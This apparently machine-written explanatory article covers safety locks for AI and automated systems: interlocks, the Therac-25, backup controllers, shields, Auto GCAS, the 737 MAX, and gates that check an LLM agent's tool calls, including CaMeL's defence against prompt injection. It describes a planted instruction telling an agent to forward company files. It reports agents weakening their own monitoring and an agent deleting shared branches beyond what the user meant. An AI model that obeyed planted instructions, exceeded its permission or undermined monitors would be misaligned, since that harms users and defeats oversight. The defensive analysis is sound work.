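# Safety locks in AI systems: safeguards that designers build in so that people can rely on them

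## What a safety lock is and why it can justify reliance

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is useful only if people act on what it produces without redoing the work themselves. A doctor who re-reads every scan gains little from software that reads scans. Yet nobody can fully inspect how a modern AI system arrives at its results. Developers train the system on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules line by line. Training produces numbers, often billions of them, whose combined effect engineers understand only in part. Testing covers only the cases that the testers thought of.

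A safety lock is a mechanism that designers build into an AI system to block, limit or stop harmful behaviour, and that works even when the system itself is performing badly. It gives people grounds to rely on the system, which means acting on its output, or letting it act, without checking each case. The phrase "safe-lock procedure" means the same thing but is not a standard technical term. Engineers speak of interlocks, fail-safes and safeguards, which they were building long before AI systems existed.

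### Interlocks, fail-safes and safe states

An interlock keeps a machine from operating until a required condition holds. In a microwave oven, for example, switches in the latch cut power to the part that produces the microwaves when the door is opened, so the oven cannot run no matter which buttons the cook presses.

A fail-safe is a design in which equipment can still fail, but the failure itself brings about a harmless condition. In railway air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off while the train runs. If a pipe splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure falls and air stored on each carriage applies the brakes, without anyone having to notice the fault.

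The safe state is the condition a lock puts the system into, such as a train at a standstill or an oven without power. Choosing one can be difficult. When the power fails in a burning building, the exits should unlock so that people can get out, but a strongroom door should stay locked. Some machines have no safe way to stop. An aircraft in flight cannot simply switch off its controls, so designers make the critical systems fail-operational. For example, they may install three identical units and compare their outputs, so that the flight can continue after one unit fails. AI systems vary in the same way. A chatbot can usually withhold an answer with little harm, but a self-driving car in the fast lane cannot simply stop steering.

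### The five parts of a lock

Every lock guards against a particular harm and needs a trigger, the power to intervene, a safe state and a rule about who may release it. The table sets these out for the oven, the train and an imaginary AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions) that pays a company's bills.

| Part | Microwave door | Train air brake | Payment limit on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
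| Harm | Microwaves reach the cook | Carriages run away | The agent sends a large sum to the wrong account |
| Trigger | The latch opens | Air pressure falls | A payment exceeds the limit |
| Power to intervene | A switch cuts the current | Stored air applies the brakes | Separate software holds the payment |
| Safe state | Oven off | Train at a standstill | Money stays where it is |
| Release | Anyone who shuts the door and presses start | The crew, once the pressure is back | A named member of staff |

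Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar checklist from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in automated machinery. Any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal that includes the limits it must enforce, the ability to change the state of the system, a way of observing that state, and a model of the process it controls. The table has no separate row for the model because the trigger depends on it. A payment limit, for instance, is based on a model in which the harmful payments are the large ones. On this view, accidents often occur when the controller's model does not match the real process. For AI, Dobbe advises expecting the trained model to fail sooner or later and focusing scrutiny on the safeguards that take effect when it does.

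### The Therac-25

The best-documented case of a manufacturer removing safety locks is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that ran ordinary software, not AI. It massively overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). They worked from lawsuits and regulators' files and could not obtain detailed information about how the manufacturer had developed the software.

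That manufacturer was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Its machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it used an electron current about 100 times stronger, which it fired at a target. A filter then evened out and weakened the X-rays. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the path of the beam. It also had a position for lining up the patient, which put a mirror in place and was not meant to be used with the beam on. The great danger was that the machine would fire a powerful beam while the turntable was in the wrong position.

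Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, could run without their computers, which only added convenience, and they kept the usual hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied on software for much of the protection. Its safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

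The first overdose took place in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), when a typical single treatment is around 200. He asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and the engineers told him that it could not. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept doing so until the machine would not continue. An AECL technician estimated that patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned that part and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In December another patient was overdosed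 in Yakima, Washington, and AECL wrote to the hospital that its machine could not have caused the injury.

Two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 finally exposed a cause. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected the entry within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, the software looked for corrections only at the start of that period. One part of the program left the beam set up for X-rays while another moved the turntable into position for electrons, and nothing checked that the two matched. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose well below the prescription, because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. In the March accident, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Both patients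 died from their overdoses. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the operator that fast typing triggered the fault. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he explained this to them.

The sixth overdose, again in Yakima, came from a different error, this one in a software interlock. During set-up, the program checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not at zero. The program added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April 1987 from complications related to the overdose.

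The Therac-20 contained the same data-entry error as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the error that was fatal in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago. Accident records are unlikely to offer a much more direct test of an interlock's value, although the two machines differed in other ways and the comparison covers only one of the two known errors.

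The Therac-25 did have locks of a kind, but two of the five parts, the triggers and the release, were weak. The triggers ran on the same software whose errors they needed to catch. The release was too easy. After a "treatment pause", operators could resume treatment with a single keystroke, up to five times in a row, and they had learned to do so because they saw harmless stoppages every day. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a review written thirty years after the accidents, gives the general rule that actions leading to a safe state should be easy and actions that can lead to an unsafe one should be hard.

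AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the letter inadequate because it described neither the defect nor the hazard. After the second Yakima accident, the agency concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. It had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatments, and it demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final repairs also included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. After any fault in the dose measurement, the operator now had to re-enter the whole prescription. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency could not be certain of having found every software error, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic consequences. The case for safety locks in AI rests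 on the same reasoning. A sound lock lets people be confident that the worst outcomes will be prevented, even when they don't know about many of the system's faults.

Leveson and Turner concluded that designers should never give software sole responsibility for safety, and should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add a computer. They also thought the accidents had more than one cause. AECL had no proper procedure for following up injury reports, clinics did not hear about one another's accidents, and fixing each error as it was found did not make the machine safe. In 2017, Leveson found that software was still replacing hardware safeguards in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. She added that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes like those in the Therac-25. Likewise, if designers misjudge which harm matters,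 a lock can work as they intended without protecting anyone.

### Reliance and trust

A lock can give people a reason to rely on a system that doesn't depend on the system's past record. Someone who understands how an air brake works can see why a split pipe will stop the train, without having watched hundreds of pipes split. The clinic in Tyler, by contrast, had a record to go on, having used its Therac-25 for two years, on more than 500 patients, before the first accident there. Most people would say this gave the staff good reason to depend on the machine, but *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a study of how people experience trustworthy AI, calls such confidence naive because it rests only on the expectation that the future will resemble the past.

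Such a person relies on the machine but may not trust it. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, such as a belief in the other party's good will or commitment, as Viehoff (2023) explains in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*. In Annette Baier's well-known example, the philosopher Immanuel Kant supposedly took his walk at so regular an hour that the people of Königsberg could organise part of their day around it. They relied on Kant but did not trust him to do anything. If he had stayed in bed one day, they would have had reason to be annoyed, but hardly to feel betrayed.

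Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to AI and argues that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy. They have no emotions, so they cannot feel good will toward us, and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do. AI does satisfy a less demanding, "rational" account of trust, but Ryan regards trust of that kind as a form of reliance.

Simion and Kelp, whose argument *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) summarises, reply that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and that good will strengthens it but isn't necessary. In their sense, an artefact can have obligations because it has functions, which come from its designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance. On their view, an AI system strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of function would be as trustworthy as anything could be. The weak point is the word "obligation", because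 a kettle also has a function, and few people would say it has an obligation to anyone to heat water.

This dispute can stay unsettled here, because a lock limits harm whether or not the system has anything like good will, and so only has to support reliance. The philosophy does help with the question of blame. On Philip Nickel's account, which Viehoff also discusses, we can expect a medical AI system to serve its purpose, but if it fails, we properly blame the people who designed it, who also designed the lock.

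A safety lock justifies reliance only for the risks it covers. A payment limit gives people good reason not to fear ruin, but they still cannot assume that each small payment is correct. Reliance is also justified only if the lock seldom fails, which somebody has to measure, and if people do not start to rely on it for things it was never meant to cover.

### Constraints around a system and safety within it

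Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) made a similar distinction in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning then-hypothetical systems that match or exceed people across a wide variety of tasks. Apart from proposals for society at large, such as regulation, they divided the proposals into external and internal constraints. External constraints restrict a system from outside to limit the damage it can do, for example by confining it to a closed environment or wiping its memory after each job. Internal constraints are part of the system's design, such as having it learn human values and act on them, or building it only to answer questions.

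The survey reported a near-consensus that external constraints might buy time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a superintelligent one. Constraints also make a system less useful, which tempts its owners to loosen them. Sotala and Yampolskiy still saw confinement as a worthwhile first line of defence, especially if it were cheap and easy to install, but warned that it could give research teams a false sense of security. They found the internal proposals no easier, because nobody knew how to specify human values precisely enough to build them in. These arguments were about hypothetical machines and had no measurements behind them, so they are mainly valuable as a record of how the field first framed the problem.

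The division still helps to classify safety locks. A system that avoids harm only because it has good values has no lock, since its safety then depends entirely on its performing well. Most locks are external, such as a second controller, a check on each action, or a filter on the system's outputs. But the boundary is not sharp, and the survey itself allowed for internal features meant to make a system easier to control from outside. It also noted that confinement is much more reliable when a system is designed for it than when it is added later. The clearest example is an off switch, which is outside the system but is of little use if the system has reasons to stop people from reaching it.

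## Backup controllers that take over from an untrusted one

Many of the controllers that engineers most want to use in cars, aircraft and robots, such as neural networks, are too complex to prove safe. One way to use them anyway is to add a second, much simpler controller that takes over before harm becomes unavoidable. The standard form of this lock is the Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that it became more important as engineers began using machine learning in controllers.

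### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has three parts. The main controller does the job, and nobody has fully verified it. The fallback controller does much less, perhaps only braking in a straight line, but engineers can check it thoroughly. The decision logic determines which of the two is in charge. A computer repeats these steps in every control cycle, the short fixed interval at which it updates its commands:

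1. Sensors measure the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. The main controller proposes a command.
3. The decision logic works out what state that command would put the machine in by the next cycle.
4. If the fallback controller could still prevent harm from that next state, the logic lets the command through. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

If the machine starts in a state from which the fallback controller can recover, then whatever happens in step 4, it can also recover from the next state and every state after that. This is the whole guarantee, and it holds no matter what the main controller does. The main controller can even be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a team can therefore retrain or replace the main controller without verifying the lock again. They add that the lock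 is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

The guarantee depends on a trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the lock to hold. In *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, this base includes the fallback controller and the switch that lets it overrule the main one. The sensors and the model used in step 3 also belong in the base. So does the computer, because the fallback controller and the decision logic must both run correctly in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes one of them and leaves the machine unprotected.

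### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The region also depends on the fallback controller, so a car with better brakes has a larger recoverable region.

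A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b travels v²/(2b) before stopping. If a vehicle is heading for a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s and its fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 100/10, or 10 metres, to stop.

Taking over at 10 metres can be too late, because the logic acts only once per cycle. If a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, the vehicle covers 1 metre between checks at constant speed. If one check finds the obstacle 10.5 metres away, the main controller stays in charge. At the next check the obstacle is 9.5 metres away, but the brakes need 10 metres, so the vehicle hits it at about 2 metres per second. The logic must therefore take over once the obstacle is within 11 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how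 long a cycle lasts.

Real vehicles need more room than this. The main controller might accelerate during the cycle, and the distance sensor might be wrong. If T is the length of the cycle, a the hardest the main controller can accelerate and e the largest error in the measured distance, the takeover distance is

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b + e

The first two terms add up to the distance covered before the next check, and the third is the stopping distance from the higher speed. The table adds these allowances one at a time, along with two for the brakes.

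| Allowance, added to those above it | Takeover distance |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance alone | 10.0 m |
| One cycle at unchanged speed | 11.0 m |
| Acceleration of up to 3 m/s² during the cycle | 11.6 m |
| Distance sensor wrong by up to 0.5 m | 12.1 m |
| Brakes that take 0.2 s to respond | 14.2 m |
| Wet road that halves the braking | 24.8 m |

Acceleration and sensor error together add about a metre, while the wet road adds more than ten. A lock designed for dry roads would pass every dry-weather test but fail in the rain. Always assuming the worst, however, makes the vehicle brake for obstacles that the main controller would easily have steered around.

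### What to fall back to

For machines that cannot stop safely, Hobbs and colleagues suggest other safe states, such as circling for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft. They simulated a 50-kilogram spacecraft that approached another over 40 minutes and had to stay at least half a kilometre away. Its fallback controller kept searching for a path to an orbit on which the craft could coast without coming closer than that, and took over when the main controller was about to leave it with no such path.

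Landing is another possible safe state. In December 2025 a private plane lost cabin pressure near Denver, and air traffic control could not reach its two pilots. Autoland, Garmin's emergency system, flew the plane to an airport and landed it. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* calls this the system's first real-world use. The plane's owner said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to resume control.

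For a simple machine, engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance. This may be impossible for a complicated one, so the computer simulates the fallback manoeuvre in each cycle and checks that it breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe. That takes less analysis beforehand, but a long simulated manoeuvre is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

Checking each manoeuvre as it comes up also means that the fallback controller need not be proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which even a neural network can serve as the fallback. If the fallback fails to produce a new plan that passes the check, the machine follows the last plan that did. The paper proves the design safe and applies it to simulated groups of F-16 fighter jets, which never collided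 even though their neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Designers must still trust the checker and its model of how an F-16 flies.

Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. Some locks therefore keep the backup in control until the machine reaches a particular state or a person releases the lock. Others avoid the abrupt switch. In each cycle, they calculate which commands would keep the machine recoverable and apply the one closest to the main controller's command. A car with this kind of lock slows gradually as it nears the wall, where plain Simplex would brake at full force. This requires more mathematics and usually more computing power.

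### Shields for learned policies

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The method requires the learner to make errors, which is a problem if it controls something that can crash. To address this, Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, placed a lock, which they called a shield, between the learner and its surroundings.

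An algorithm computes a shield from a safety rule, written in formal logic, and a simplified model that lists what could happen after each action. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The unmarked states form the recoverable region. Within this region, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead outside it.

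One test case was a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve has to keep each new setting for at least three time steps. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and an open valve adds up to 2 litres per step. Opening the valve at 95 litres could bring the level to 101 before the valve can close again, so the shield blocks it from opening at that level.

A shield can offer the learner only safe actions, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. Either way, training is safe from the first step if the model is right, and the learner spends no time exploring disastrous actions. When the shield replaces an action, the designers have to decide how to score the original choice. They can penalise it, which teaches the learner to avoid it, or credit it with the reward the replacement earned, which gives the learner no incentive to avoid it. A policy trained the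 second way may be unsafe on its own, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

A shield that guards against every possible outcome can block almost every action. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, for example, the shield would have to keep a car parked. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen et al., 2020) instead uses a model that gives each outcome a probability. For each action, the method computes the chance of breaking the safety rule within a set number of steps, and the shield blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated service robots, shielded learners needed orders of magnitude fewer rounds of training than unshielded ones.

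A probabilistic shield does not rule out harm. If each step carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 steps would be about 63 percent. The shield also relies on estimated probabilities, and there may be little data for estimating the probability of rare accidents.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from a human pilot, has one of the best-documented records of any backup controller in real emergencies. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than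 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system uses GPS and a digital terrain database. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began its recovery manoeuvre at that moment, and compares this path with the terrain below. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. When the predicted path, plus a safety buffer, touches the terrain, the system takes over. It gives control back as soon as the jet will clear the ground.

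Auto GCAS acts late on purpose, because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground deliberately. To find out how late it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers counted back from the last moment at which the manoeuvre would work, with the jet just scraping the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a later takeover should not interrupt anyone who knows what they are doing.

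Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because pilots switch off a system that annoys them. During development, one pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, or choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying.

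According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gave the latest tally of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved when it announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). The F-35 has had a version since 2019, and the US Navy is to install one on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

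The 98 percent figure comes from an organisation that helped develop the system, and the count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Some of the pilots might also have recovered without it. But an unconscious student in a steep dive had very little chance of recovering, and a dozen saves since 2014 are strong evidence that the lock works in the situations it was built for.

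The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) cannot work if it loses power. On 6 May 2023 an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea and partly lost electrical power 11 seconds later, as it entered cloud. The United States Air Force accident report found that the fault made the pilot's main horizon display unreliable without any warning and also disabled Auto GCAS, which is designed partly to protect pilots who become disoriented in cloud. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The pilot could not tell which way was up and ejected 710 feet above the ground, with minor injuries. The $29 million jet was destroyed.

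### The Boeing 737 MAX

A lock that takes control can also cause an accident. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s. They were mounted further forward and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one per flight.

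On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a miscalibrated sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. The pilots corrected it with switches on their controls, but MCAS could act again a few seconds after each correction. It did so more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. On 10 March 2019 false readings from one sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. That crew knew about MCAS and cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but they could not move the tail by hand at high speed. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

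Auto GCAS could in principle fail in a similar way. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty navigation system might lead it to roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. To prevent this, its designers included separate monitors that look for failures in the equipment it depends on. If they find one, the system does not activate. MCAS had no such check and did not compare its two sensors, which disagreed widely on both flights.

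A false activation also has different effects in the two systems. A needless pull-up from Auto GCAS is alarming, but it normally takes the jet away from the ground and then stops. MCAS moved the aircraft towards the ground, which was close soon after take-off, and could repeat the movement indefinitely. The fighter pilots had learned about their system in training, were notified on their display when it acted, and could interrupt it. The Lion Air crew had to work out within a few minutes what was moving the tail.

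Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, corrected these faults. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column. A lock that shuts itself off when its inputs look wrong will sometimes be off when people need it, as the pilot over Osan found. But shutting off is the better way to fail for a system that can fly an airliner into the ground, provided the crew know the protection is gone and can fly without it.

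### Where the method stops working

A backup controller needs a safe state that it can reach in time. A car in a motorway tunnel may have no such state, since stopping in its lane could cause a collision from behind. Software agents often have no equivalent of brakes.

The method also needs a usable model of how the machine and its surroundings behave, and any proof of safety holds only for that model. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, notes that engineers have traditionally defined the safety of control systems as staying within known safe sets. It describes the hard problem as dealing with events that nobody anticipated when defining those sets. It also notes that a monitor has no ground truth to compare its readings with while the system runs. The vehicle in the earlier example will stop for any obstacle that its sensors report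 in time. But if the distance comes from a neural network that interprets camera images, and the network does not recognise a pedestrian lying in the road, the decision logic has no obstacle to measure and the fallback controller never takes over.

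## Gates that check an agent's actions before they happen

Most current software agents rely on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. The model can act only by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "transfer 200 dollars to this account", which ordinary software then carries out. A gate checks each call before the software runs it, and allows or blocks it. Shields do the same for learned controllers, but they need a model of what each action could lead to, which rarely exists for an agent with access to email and the web.

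### Following one tool call

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in everyday use. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and auto mode checks its actions so that users need not approve each one. In an example from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and tried to delete all those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would handle that call as follows:

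1. The gate compares the call with a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as searching files. Deletion is not on the list.
2. It checks whether the call only edits files inside the project folder, where the user can review changes later. This call does more than that.
3. A second language model, acting as a judge, gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. It flags the deletion.
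4. The judge considers the call again, this time reasoning step by step. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The judge blocks the call.
5. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it has to stop and a person takes over. If no person is available, the program ends.

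A gate's safe state is that the action has not happened, which makes gates easier to design than backup controllers. But a block halfway through a job can still cause trouble, for example if the agent has cancelled a customer's old booking and cannot make the new one.

### Permissions and sandboxes

A gate has less to catch if the agent can do less. The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the permissions the job requires. For instance, an agent that answers questions about a company's accounts needs permission to read them but not to move money.

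Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, apply this principle to a proposed assistant for the staff who run a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. At first the assistant would only read measurements, alarm records and manuals. Later it could also suggest a few commands that experts had approved in advance, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. Only staff with the right role could use a command, and they would have to confirm it after seeing exactly what it would do. Fixed checks would then block the command if the detector were in the wrong state, for example because of an unexpected beam condition. The team has not yet reported how well the plan works.

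A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can work freely because its actions have no effect outside. A programming agent might edit a copy of some code on a machine with no network connection, and a person would later decide which changes to keep. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious. Somebody has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the internet or the user's own machine breaks the isolation. Many tasks people want agents to do, such as booking a flight, need that access.

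Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a model must never have the power to authorise the actions it proposes. They would let software carry out low-risk actions automatically, have a person confirm medium-risk ones, and require a separate check for high-risk ones. The system should block an action when it is unclear who gave the instruction. The gate must also be out of the agent's reach, because agents have weakened their own monitoring. The Straits Times reported two such cases in October 2026, in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

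### Fixed rules and judges

Auto mode's list of harmless tools is a fixed rule, so the same call always gets the same result, and anyone can inspect the list. Fixed rules suit conditions that a programmer can write down exactly, such as a spending limit, but they are much less useful when the decision depends on what the user meant. For example, no list of commands can settle whether "clean up old branches" gives permission to delete the branches on a shared server. A language model can interpret the request, but it will sometimes be wrong.

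Anthropic gives its judge only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect the verdict, and it leaves out whatever the agent has read because that material could contain planted instructions. As a result, the judge's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

A gate can err by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false block). On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, auto mode had a false-block rate of 0.4 percent. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed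 to.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, tested auto mode for this weakness with tasks that made the user's goal clear but not how far the permission extended. The gate missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 20 percent of the actions within it, according to a summary of the paper, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The gate does far better on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it blocked 89 percent of 1,053 such commands, many more than human testers did.

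The miss rate was 11 percent on obvious dangers, 17 percent on real cases and 81 percent on deliberately ambiguous ones. Anthropic had strengthened the gate before the last of its own tests, so the three figures do not all describe the same version. Still, a miss rate means little unless people know which cases it came from. Anthropic has since added hard denials, which are actions the judge should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

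### Separating instructions from data

An agent's actions are harder to check when someone is trying to misuse the agent. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its data as text, with no firm boundary between them.

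CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, creates such a boundary outside the model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three main parts. A privileged model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a plan as a short computer program. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It labels each piece of information with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a set of rules before every tool call.

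Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a discussion channel and tell him that the meeting is at three. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from them.
3. Send the text "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

If one of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the company's files, the agent does not forward them, because the plan has no step for doing so and the model that wrote the plan never reads the messages. A planted message could still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong address, so that the email goes to a stranger even though the plan is correct. The labels help prevent this. The address carries a label showing that it came from an untrusted source, and a rule can forbid sending anything to such an address without further checks.

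*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee mathematically. If information passes the test for being trusted, no change to the untrusted material could have altered it. In the example, an attacker can change where the email goes but not its text, which came from the user. The guarantee doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

This design restricts what the agent can do. A user might ask an agent to carry out whatever tasks a colleague has listed in an email. The privileged model cannot plan these steps without reading the email, and reading it would end the separation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that this kind of design has no solution for such tasks.

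The guarantee also does not automatically extend to teams of agents, because one agent can pass on untrusted material that the next treats as an instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it on its own, and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. The agents completed somewhat fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

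### Which rules a gate can enforce

CaMeL checks its rules one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that some rules cannot be checked this way. For example, a company might require its security agent to always resolve an incident or pass it to a specialist team before finishing, and no single action breaks that rule.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce exactly, never letting a violation through or blocking an action that complies. Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments for a user.

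One of its rules is a spending cap, which limits how much the assistant may pay any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already paid someone $200 and then $250 that day. The gate would block a further payment of $100, which would bring the total to $550, but allow one of $50. It needs only a reliable clock and enough memory for the totals to apply this rule without error, however the assistant behaves.

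Ray's first theorem generalises from this case. A gate can enforce a rule exactly if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- Every violation becomes final at some particular action, after which nothing could put it right.
- The gate can recognise that action in advance from what the agent has already done, using its own memory and facts it can check without error.

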